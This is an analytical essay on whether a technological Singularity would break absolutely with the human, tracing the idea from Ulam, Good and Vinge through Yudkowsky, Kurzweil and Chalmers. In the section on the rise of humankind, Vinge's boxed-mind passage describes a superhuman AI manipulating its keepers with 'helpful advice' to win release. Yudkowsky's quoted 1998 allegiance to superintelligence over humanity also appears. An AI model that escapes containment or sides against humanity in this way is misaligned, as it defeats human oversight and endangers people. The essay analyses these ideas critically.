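# Would a Technological Singularity Break Absolutely with the Human?

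## What the claim says and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, which then drives further progress. On one view, it would be an absolute discontinuity: no human trait, value or identity would carry across it, and nobody before it could know anything about what came after. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits, reply either that humans will merge with the new minds or that the new minds will be humanity's heirs.

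The dispute depends largely on the meaning of a few terms. "Human" can mean a biological species, or it can mean what members of that species have in common, namely their emotions, ways of reasoning and attachments to one another. The two senses usually coincide, but a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, a procedure called uploading, would belong to no species and might still be human in the second sense. A transhuman is someone whom technology has taken past the ordinary limits of memory, lifespan or intellect but whom everyone else would still recognise as a familiar kind of person. A posthuman descends from humans or from their technology and is no longer human. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. The last two terms are not interchangeable, because posthumans might be no cleverer than people are now, and a superintelligence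 might have a rather human character.

### From a memorial article to a NASA symposium

The present sense of the word "singularity" goes back to Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute to his late friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the way familiar to them. Ulam gave the matter one sentence and did not say which of them had used the word. He did not mention thinking machines or say whether anyone could foresee what lay past the singularity.

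The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. According to his note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the text was based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, first drafted in April 1963, and slightly amended in May 1964. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

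Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He wrote little about the world after the explosion. He declined to guess the principles that later machines would devise, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing all of them. But in the same paper that introduced the idea of a runaway, he wrote that man would probably construct his *deus ex machina* in his own image, which suggests he expected it to resemble humans.

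The claim that we cannot know what lies beyond the singularity came from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science-fiction author who taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and first used it in print in a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He predicted that history would then reach an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Part of his evidence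 was that science-fiction writers already found they could not extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later he expanded the column into a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the Singularity, he claimed, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He supported this conclusion chiefly by comparing the Singularity to the rise of humankind among the animals. He listed four routes to the Singularity: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together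 with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhumanly intelligent; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Three of these routes start from human beings, so the paper also described ways in which humans might themselves become superhuman.

Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about normal technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essential part, and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview, also excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he did credit von Neumann with the view that the future would become unknowable. That reading is generous, because Ulam's sentence describes human affairs ending in their present form, not an inability to know what replaces them.

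### What the mathematical metaphor does and does not carry

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from two sciences, one of which is physics, where it refers to part of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation explains the image using Stephen Hawking's work. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary behind which light disappears from view. The singularity is at the centre, where, in Hawking's words, the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". Popular accounts of the technological Singularity tend to conflate the two because they draw on both the idea that nobody can see past the horizon and the idea that the rules fail at the singularity.

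In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well-behaved, and a worked case shows how ordinary-looking growth can arrive at one. Suppose that some quantity x, say a measure of technological capability, starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent a year at first. Suppose also that its rate of increase is proportional to the square of its level:

x′ = 0.05x², with x(0) = 1.

Dividing by x² and integrating gives −1/x = 0.05t − 1, and therefore

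x(t) = 1/(1 − 0.05t).

The first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, and the one after that takes two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and at year 20 the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no value. In exponential growth, by comparison, the increase is proportional to the level itself (x′ = 0.05x), and in a slower law it is proportional to the square root of the level. All three start at a level of 1 and initially grow at 5 per cent a year.

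| Year | Square-root law | Exponential law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After five years, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the curves apart. The exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. It doubles about every fourteen years for as long as the law holds, and no date on it is special.

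Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the general rule. If X′ = gX^φ, X grows exponentially when the exponent φ equals 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when φ exceeds 1. Good gave a reason to expect feedback from intelligence to the design of better machines, and all three laws in the table contain feedback. His argument does not settle how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next one, which determines whether the feedback leads to an explosion.

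Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that derives the square law from modest assumptions about population and technology. Output depends on technology A and population L through Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. Population always adjusts until output per head is at subsistence. Technology improves at the rate A′ = BLA, because more people have more ideas and new ideas build on old ones. Since output per head is fixed, L is proportional to a power of A, and its proportional growth rate is (1−α)/α times that of A. The proportional growth rate of A is BL, so L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L². This is the square law, under which population becomes infinite on a finite date.

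Population did not become infinite. Sandberg mentions that it left the hyperbolic path in the 1970s, which the systems theorist Francis Heylighen interprets as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each. A simple law had described the growth for a long time, until different causes took over. Some growth economists rule out exponents above 1 in advance because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg answers that a model can be useful without holding forever. It can fit the present and the near future and then stop applying, and the infinity in the equation marks roughly when that will happen.

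Vinge meant his own metaphor in the same modest way. Replying to critics in 1998, he denied that anything in his version becomes infinite and called that implication probably the greatest weakness of the name. He wanted the term to mean "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and some more complicated description is necessary. A slide in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) repeated the point, describing the Singularity by analogy with mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and by analogy with physics as a place where the rules change and what comes beyond is intrinsically less predictable. So the objection that nothing in nature reaches infinity addresses a claim Vinge did not make. His reply also makes the Singularity a weaker claim, though, because simple models fail often, as the population curve did, and such a failure is far from the end of everything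 human.

### Three breaks under one name

Those 1998 replies were part of the most careful early examination of the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the participants.

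One of the eight was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained that people were using a single word for at least three things. He named them verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast, so that its curve looks vertical. Superintelligence means that minds greater than human come into existence. Unpredictability means that beyond a certain point nobody can know in advance what the world will be like. Bostrom had begun to separate them a year earlier, when a correspondent defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied, the Singularity depends on who is looking. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no Singularity for him, however immense the acceleration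 and however explosive the growth in computing power. (He also had doubts about unpredictability itself, which belong with the question of forecasting.)

Vinge accepted the separation and used it to narrow his claim, writing that verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. By then, Vinge (1998) had already argued in *Singularity* that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This definition no longer includes speed and treats understanding as a matter of degree.

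Anders Sandberg, another participant, had divided the meanings differently. His Transcension is a change, through augmentation or uploading, that turns people into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is where an S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which the world becomes too strange for anyone now to predict or understand. By 2009 Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, ranging from accelerating change to infinite progress, though he said few if any people found infinite progress plausible. He still reported three main groupings (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) and credited Bostrom with noticing them first.

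Together, these classifications contain three claims. A break in pace means that change becomes abrupt. Bostrom's verticality is the plainest statement of this, and the Inflexion Point adds that the steep stretch will end. A break in knowledge means that nobody can know the aftermath beforehand. A break in nature means that what follows is not human. Neither list isolates this last claim. Superintelligence does not imply it, because a superintelligent mind could be recognisably human, and Sandberg's Transcension combines it with the claim that the successors are unknowable.

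Each of the three can occur alone. Vinge's "glut of technical riches" would be a break in pace without a change of nature, because many inventions would appear and people would fail to absorb them, but the people themselves would be the same as before. Rapid change can also be predictable. The square law in the table is as abrupt as any curve could be, yet anyone who has the formula can say years ahead that the value at year 19 will be 20.

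The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell supplied examples of a break in knowledge alone. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts his idea of "singular points", at which an imperceptible difference decides which of two outcomes follows. These include a frost-loosened rock balanced on a mountainside, a small spark that may or may not kindle a great forest, and a little word that sets the world fighting. Prediction is impossible in these cases, but history does not speed up and people remain as human as before.

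A break in nature without the other two is harder to picture, but Sandberg gives a model of one that he calls linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y = a + bt. If X is 100 and the machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, they reach the human level in year 45. Progress never accelerates, and the date is easy to calculate in advance. If machines then displace people, the successors are of another kind. Sandberg adds that the crossing might still feel sudden. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences below it, so steady progress could look like a long period of nothing followed by a leap.

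The word "absolute" makes all three claims universal, so a single exception would refute any of them. An abrupt change can still have an intermediate stage. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, with a hard takeoff that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Even during those 100 hours, some things could pass from the old world to the new. An absolute break in pace would leave no intermediate stage. The square law has such a point only at year 20, where Vinge declined to take the mathematics literally.

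The ordinary and absolute claims differ especially widely on what people can know about the future. A contributor to the online debate remarked, in *Re: The Singularity*, that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, nor could people in 1898 have predicted 1998. Benjamin Franklin nonetheless thought of cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival. Forecasters normally fail to pick the right future from the ones they can imagine. On this contributor's reading, Vinge worried that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. The absolute claim goes at least that far, holding that nothing about the aftermath of a singularity, however general, could be known beforehand. Vinge's 1983 term "impenetrable" comes close to this claim, but his 1998 phrase "less understandable" is much weaker.

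An absolute break in nature requires that posthumans keep no trait, value or continuity of identity from the people who came before them. Successors who lacked something essential to being human, or enough of what humans share, would not be human, but they could still inherit something from humans, as French did from Latin. A machine of the kind Good expected, built in its maker's image, would keep some human traits, so the break would not be absolute.

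## The case for an absolute break

Vinge's 1993 paper is still the fullest argument that what follows the Singularity will not be human. *The Coming Technological Singularity* is an essay, not a formal proof, but its reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than human ones.
2. Once those minds drive progress, it will go much faster, and they will create minds more intelligent than themselves.
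3. The most capable of them will differ from people in kind as well as in speed. They will be able to copy themselves, merge with one another and change their size.
4. People's ideas of the self, and of good and evil, assume separate minds that hardly change and exchange only a little information.
5. Ideas that rest on an assumption stop working where the assumption is false.

The argument's conclusion is that the human era will end soon after the Singularity, and that people's present models of the world, including their moral ones, will not fit what comes next.

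Vinge's argument falls short of an absolute break. It would also need the premise that every human trait and value depends on having a separate and stable self. Vinge did not claim this, and parts of his paper contradict it.

### The rise of humankind as a model

Vinge also used the comparison with the rise of humankind to explain why he expected a sudden acceleration. Animals can adapt to problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. In natural selection, the world acts as its own simulator, because a new design succeeds or fails as real creatures live or die. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A hunter, for example, can imagine how a trap might fail and fix it before using it. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would create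 a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

The analogy gives fair reason to expect a break in pace, but it is a poor model for an absolute break in nature, because humans kept much of what they had as animals, including hunger, fear and attachment to their young. Vinge mentioned one such inheritance, the "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that make people treat competition as deadly. He worried that superhumans who started out as people would keep it, and suggested that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with a core of "fang and talon". If he was right to worry, an animal trait has already survived the transition from animals to humans and could survive the one from humans to superhumans.

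Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge used it to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which Vinge found hard to describe directly, so he used a dog as an analogy. A dog's mind running a million times faster than normal would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but he doubted that this would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence mistakenly pictured only the faster mind.

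The dog example makes a good case that speed cannot replace a missing ability. It does not establish that humans lack abilities in the way dogs do, or that any level of mind is as far above the human one as ours is above a dog's. Vinge also remarked in passing that a dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired before being sped up. Such a dog would differ in kind from other dogs, but it might still remember its owner. In the same way, a mind with strong superhumanity could still inherit something from humans.

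He pointed to science-fiction writers, as he had in 1983, as evidence that people could already sense the break. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to posthumans.

That observation about the genre is accurate, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Vinge drew. A novelist needs particular characters whose motives readers can follow, and posthumans may make bad protagonists. A writer who could not convincingly describe a posthuman's day might still know general facts about posthumans. The wall is evidence of a limit on what people in the early 1990s could imagine in detail, but it is little evidence about whether posthumans would share anything with humans.

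### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge's more original argument assumes the best outcome he could think of, in which humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unaltered kindly, and everyone lives for as long as the universe allows. Even then, he argued, the Singularity would contradict some of people's most deeply held notions of being. One reason is that an immortal mind would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person it began as. The other concerns the boundaries between minds.

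People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which have low bandwidth. Vinge thought that a brain-to-computer link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help a stroke patient who could otherwise only pick from menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than that of speech. If minds are linked at high enough bandwidth, it is not obvious where one stops and the next begins. Superhuman entities could copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

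From this he concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He gave no worked cases, but they are easy to supply. A mind might make a thousand copies of itself to do an afternoon's work, then merge them again. Whether a thousand people had died or none would depend on whether merging ends a life. If one copy had committed fraud before the merger, a court would have to either punish a mind most of which did nothing wrong or let the guilty part go free. Promises, property and consent raise the same difficulty, since each settles who owes what to whom.

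These cases show that a moral code for separate individuals would need heavy revision, but not that it would be useless. Human minds already change over time, and courts have to decide how far a person of sixty is responsible for what he did at twenty. When companies merge or split, courts can usually still trace their debts.

Vinge also thought that some notions of ethics would apply in the new era. One was the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good and which says that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends did not believe it because the benefit of following it is so hard to state. Another was a set of rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Two minds that exchanged as much with each other as each did internally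 might then count as one. Both ideas assume that some separate minds remain, since a rule about superiors and inferiors, for example, would have no use in a world with only one mind.

The picture also has a bleak side, which Vinge said closely resembled his own worst case. In his version, posthumans keep minds of human ability as components of larger systems. Some only process signals, and he compared these to whales. Others are very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet he thought they might be the closest thing in the new environment to what we now call human. This future is horrible, possibly worse than extinction, but human traits still survive in it.

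In *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020), the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek draws on Hegel and psychoanalysis to examine how linked minds bear on subjectivity. One chapter covers the idea of a wired brain "and its Limitation". A reviewer for the Italian magazine Doppiozero summarised the theme as the possibility that our brains will one day cease to be islands of subjectivity. The reviewer objected to the Italian edition's title, which promises a "posthuman brain", because Žižek never speaks of one. Žižek takes the word "Singularity" from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and uses it differently from Vinge. He means a godlike space of shared awareness, which people would enter by connecting their brains to machines and through them to one another.

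In an essay from the same year, Žižek argued that minds could not be linked subjectively on this scale. They could be linked only objectively, through a network of machines that read each person's mental states, and he called the vast collective experience a dangerous myth. He also thought it utopian to expect individuals to control their own connection. Machines might wire people's brains without their noticing, and the ability to isolate oneself would then be a new kind of freedom and power.

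Suppose a device reads one person's toothache and produces a matching pain in someone else. Two people are now in pain, and increasing the bandwidth does not obviously turn them into one. If Žižek is right, high bandwidth is not enough to merge two egos, and the separate self could outlast the technology that Vinge expected to dissolve it. Vinge's moral argument would still hold in part, because copying a mind or changing its size creates puzzles about responsibility whether or not two subjects become one. But Žižek does not defend smooth continuity. In 2019 he wrote that people could only experience the entry into this posthuman dimension as a catastrophe, the end of their world, and he asked whether anyone would still be there to experience it in a human sense.

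### Yudkowsky's statement of 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made the most extreme version of the claim in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 exchange. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them" he was with Them.

His argument was that people go wrong as soon as they ask how the Singularity will change our world, because the question carries over assumptions from that world. To argue properly about life afterwards, one would have to state the argument so completely that one could program it into an AI with no background knowledge at all. The usual assumptions would fail this test. They come from norms that people have observed, the norms come from chains of causes, and the chains go back to evolution, the large-scale laws of physics or the game theory of mortal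 beings. Yudkowsky claimed that none of these would survive:

- Evolution sometimes beats intelligent design but would not beat superintelligent design, so superior force would annul whatever evolution had dictated.
- Large-scale physics is wasteful. A basketball in flight ties up an enormous number of particles that could be computing, just to trace a path that a simple integral describes. A superintelligence would simulate the ball and use the matter for something else.
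- Game theory needs agents with conflicting goals and limited resources. Yudkowsky asked whether there would be any conflict, any scarcity, or even more than one agent.

"Our world is too deeply grounded in stupidity to survive superintelligence", he concluded. Individuals might reach the other side, but human civilisation would not.

The central gap in Yudkowsky's reasoning is that a norm can outlast its cause. Evolution probably gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was scarce, and the taste remains where sugar is plentiful. Yudkowsky could reply that superintelligences would have the power to remove any such leftover norm. That is true if they are as strong as he supposed, but his argument then depends on whether they would want to. His treatment of game theory is weaker still, since it consists of questions. If several superintelligences with different aims share limited matter,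 game theory applies to them as it does to people.

In his own account, reason and moral truth also survive the Singularity. He expected the new entities to be better than humans at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, and he thought any rational argument against the Singularity would occur to them too. He saw that this view depended on morality being a matter of truth. If morality is instead arbitrary and rooted in evolution, he wrote, he "could be suicidally wrong".

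Yudkowsky later abandoned much of this, above all the confidence that a superintelligence would arrive at good goals without help. He came to think that it would pursue whatever goals its makers had built into it, whether or not they intended them. On this later view, whether anything human survives depends on whether the people who build the first superintelligences succeed in giving them good goals, not on intelligence alone.

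### A history without its subject

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history at Bielefeld University, makes a case for a break without making any predictions about machines. *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* (Simon, 2018) starts from the idea that a historical narrative typically has a central subject, which changes but remains the same thing throughout. A history of France, for example, has France as its subject. Between about 1750 and 1850, European thinkers came to speak of history as a single process with humanity as its subject. They disagreed about what drove that process. Condorcet described it as the unlimited improvement of human faculties, Hegel as a growing consciousness of freedom, and Marx and Engels as a class struggle that would end in a classless society.

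Posthumanity would remove that subject. As Simon uses the word, a posthuman outperforms humans and is also something other than human, so its arrival cannot be a continuation of human history. Between human and posthuman, he writes, there is "no continuity in change, only change without continuity". He uses this to criticize transhumanists who call themselves heirs of the Enlightenment. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003 defines transhumanism in two ways, as a movement to improve the human condition and as the study of technologies for overcoming fundamental human limitations. Enlightenment thinkers promised to develop a potential that humanity already had, and in Simon's view only the first definition fits that promise.

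Simon generalizes the idea in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019). He calls a change unprecedented when it replaces the subject of the change, unlike a kingdom becoming a republic, which alters the country's condition but leaves it the same country. His main examples are nuclear war, runaway climate change and artificial intelligence, and in *History Begins in the Future* (2018) he applies the term directly to the technological singularity.

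Simon makes the most careful argument for treating the break as a change in who exists, and it counters the habit of describing everything new as the latest stage of something old. But he says his argument does not depend on whether any of these events happens. He is describing how Western societies have imagined the future since the Second World War, and a widespread expectation of a break is not evidence that one will occur.

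Simon's examples from the past also show that "unprecedented" is weaker than "absolute". One is the campaign to remove statues of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes from universities in South Africa and Oxford. On Simon's reading, the protesters saw themselves as people who could never have put up such a statue, and so as cut off from those who had. Another is the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that human rights were invented in the 1970s and did not develop from an ancient idea. Yet the protesters in Oxford belonged to the same university and the same species as the people they disowned. If such episodes have the structure of unprecedented change, then a great deal can stay the same through a change of that kind.

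The inference from "no single subject" to "no continuity" has another weakness. Simon leaves open whether every historical narrative needs a central subject, and storytellers can choose a wider one. Big history starts with the birth of the universe and treats humanity as one part of the story, and a history of intelligence on Earth could include both people and their successors. Simon replies that such stories make what is new seem familiar by fitting it into an old pattern. He accepts that they are legitimate, and that the idea of posthumanity depends on humanity because posthumanity is defined by what it replaces. His objection concerns what these stories cause people to overlook, and it gives no reason to think that posthumans would inherit nothing.

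### From very different to absolutely different

Two things can differ enormously in some respects and not at all in others, so strangeness alone, however great, does not make a break absolute. Vinge seems to have recognized this. Just after rejecting the classical frame of good and evil, he wrote that mind and self would be far more changeable than in the past, but that posthumans could forever keep much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought. He also wrote that the new era fits "the larger tradition of change and cooperation that started long ago", perhaps before biological life.

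These two remarks do not count equally against an absolute break. Vinge used "the older tradition" to mean ideas such as the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis's case that mutually beneficial partnerships are the great driving force of evolution. Both describe new forms developing gradually from old ones, but gradual change does not guarantee that anything of the original survives. The partnerships Margulis studied did leave traces, since the mitochondria in human cells still carry DNA from the bacteria they once were. But if Cairns-Smith was right about the crystals, living things today show no obvious sign of them. Posthumans could likewise descend from people through an unbroken series of partnerships and retain nothing human.

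The remark about knowledge, memory and thought is the direct counterexample, because people have these things now and posthumans could have them later. A defender of the absolute break might answer that they would no longer be the same things. A memory is normally of something that happened to the person remembering it. When several minds merge, the record of a childhood may persist without there being any particular person whose childhood it was, and such a record is perhaps closer to an archive than to a memory. This reply may well be right about memory, and it also applies to loyalty, privacy and forgiveness, which need at least two people who stay distinct.

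Vinge's argument does not work for everything on his list. A mind that merged with others every evening, and so had no isolated self, could still know that 17 is prime, follow a proof, and care whether the proof is correct. The argument therefore threatens some human values much more than others, most of all those that concern relations between separate people.

He also did not promise that the rest would survive. "Need never" states a possibility, and he listed the physical extinction of the human race as another. If machines killed everyone and erased every record, very little that was human might remain. But the machines' actions would cause that outcome. It does not follow from their being more intelligent than people or having a different kind of self.

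## Continuity by merger: humans who become the new minds

Ray Kurzweil expects people to become part machine rather than be replaced by machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would add non-biological intelligence to their brains until it did nearly all of their thinking. Nobody could then draw a clear line between human and machine, and the resulting civilisation would still be human. He held to this view in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

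Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* summarises the stages of the merger Kurzweil predicts. First, people's messages, photographs and videos would make it possible to build digital copies of them, with their memories and personality traits. Kurzweil calls such a copy "You 2". Brain-computer interfaces would then bring artificial components into people's decisions, and tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries. By 2045, he predicts, the combination will have multiplied intelligence a millionfold. In an interview excerpted in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he said people would not "carry around a separate part", because the AI would go inside the brain.

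### What Kurzweil thinks will last

Kurzweil has one answer for individuals and another for the species. He holds that an individual is a pattern whose matter can change, a view philosophers call patternism. In the 2005 book he compared himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays much the same although the water is always new. Bodies already replace most of their molecules over time. He argues that if a person can survive that, they can also survive gradually gaining artificial parts.

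In Kurzweil's account, the species continues through its habit of going beyond limits. He wrote in 2005 that this habit would remain unmistakably human whatever else changed, and he has hardly altered the claim since. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company developing a brain-computer interface. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying at the announcement that the whole point of humans is "to go to greater frontiers, expand who we are". Two months later he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans". He added that people had made the machines with language, which had not come from Mars.

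This definition makes continuity too easy to achieve. Whatever people became by expanding would count as human because they had expanded, so no such change could be a break. The definition would also exclude some people who are obviously human, such as a monk who wants no new frontiers, and it might include a machine that had killed everyone and kept improving itself. Other transhumanists are more cautious. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) quotes their *Transhumanist FAQ* as describing posthumans as "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". Kurzweil himself told an interviewer for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that the Singularity is where "we no longer have control of AI". That is an odd description of AI that will have become part of us, unless "we" means the people who have not merged.

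Some in the industry see merging mainly as a way to avoid being replaced. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Torres (2026) replies in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that merging would also end humanity. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age and could pass memories to one another at will, so biological humans would have to class them as a new species, "digital posthumans".

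Torres is probably right about the species, but a mind can leave the species and keep what its members have in common. The argument about shared memories is more serious. Torres expects sharing them to end in one enormous hive mind, which is close to what Vinge expected and what Žižek doubted that machines could bring about. Torres also thinks that only the very rich would be allowed to merge. In 1993, one of Vinge's informal reviewers similarly worried that amplifying individual intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". If so, merger would give continuity to a few people, and everyone else would face superhuman minds from the outside.

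### What implants and brain maps can do so far

Present devices are far from any of this. Elon Musk's Neuralink makes an implant about the size of a coin, with 64 fine wires whose electrodes pick up signals from neurons. In November 2026, Forlini reported in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (2026) that about 26 people were using it, up from seven a year earlier. All of them have severe disabilities, and the implant lets them send messages or play video games without moving. Its rival Synchron had implanted a less invasive device in 15 people. No brain implant was yet on the American market, and the head of another implant company thought the first clearance might come in three or four years.

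Devices that need no surgery are less precise. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, expects them to be part of daily life by the end of the decade. His best evidence in *The mind becomes readable* is a system that Meta and several European laboratories tested in the summer of 2026. It records the brain's magnetic signals from outside the skull while people type, and it identified 61 per cent of the words correctly. Subsense, Kurzweil's company, hopes to send magnetically controlled particles into the brain through the nose. According to Oreskovic, it is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

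These systems mostly carry commands out of the brain. They restore abilities that patients have lost, and as C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* points out, none makes a healthy person more intelligent. Kurzweil's merger needs signals to travel both ways and machinery to do some of the thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge thought that tapping into the optic nerve would be hard, but that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested giving animal embryos the connection so that their brains could grow around it.

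Uploading is further away still. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The following year the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A working emulation would also have to reproduce how each neuron responds and how its connections change as the animal learns, much of which a wiring diagram leaves out. Since nobody can test uploading on a person, philosophers have relied on thought experiments.

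### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Kurzweil usually talks about adding to the brain, and C5N describes his later stages as leaving the biological brain unaltered. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, thinks additions will not be enough to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, and that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", Chalmers asks what would become of someone who did this.

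Chalmers imagines a tiny robot that attaches to one neuron. It learns how the neuron responds to inputs and which other neurons it connects to. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place and sends the processing to a computer by radio. Robots repeat this across the brain until no biological neurons remain. Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, so each new part interacts with its neighbours exactly as the old part did. The patient therefore behaves normally throughout and continues to report being conscious.

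There are three things that could happen to the patient's consciousness during the procedure:

- It could vanish all at once, when the robots replace one particular part. Chalmers asks us to replace that part in ten smaller steps, and then to divide the steps again. Either the loss turns out to be gradual after all, or a single neuron makes the difference between a full conscious life and none, which he finds extremely unlikely.
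- It could fade. At some stage the patient might then see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while describing colours and music as accurately as ever and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious mind could be so badly wrong about itself while working perfectly.
- It could stay as it was, which he thinks is by far the most plausible outcome.

The case against fading is persuasive but not conclusive. Some people with damage to the visual cortex sincerely insist that they can see, so a mind can be badly wrong about its own experience. Unlike Chalmers's patient, though, these people bump into furniture. Someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious could still accept fading, but would have to say that a person could lose all experience without anyone noticing, including the person.

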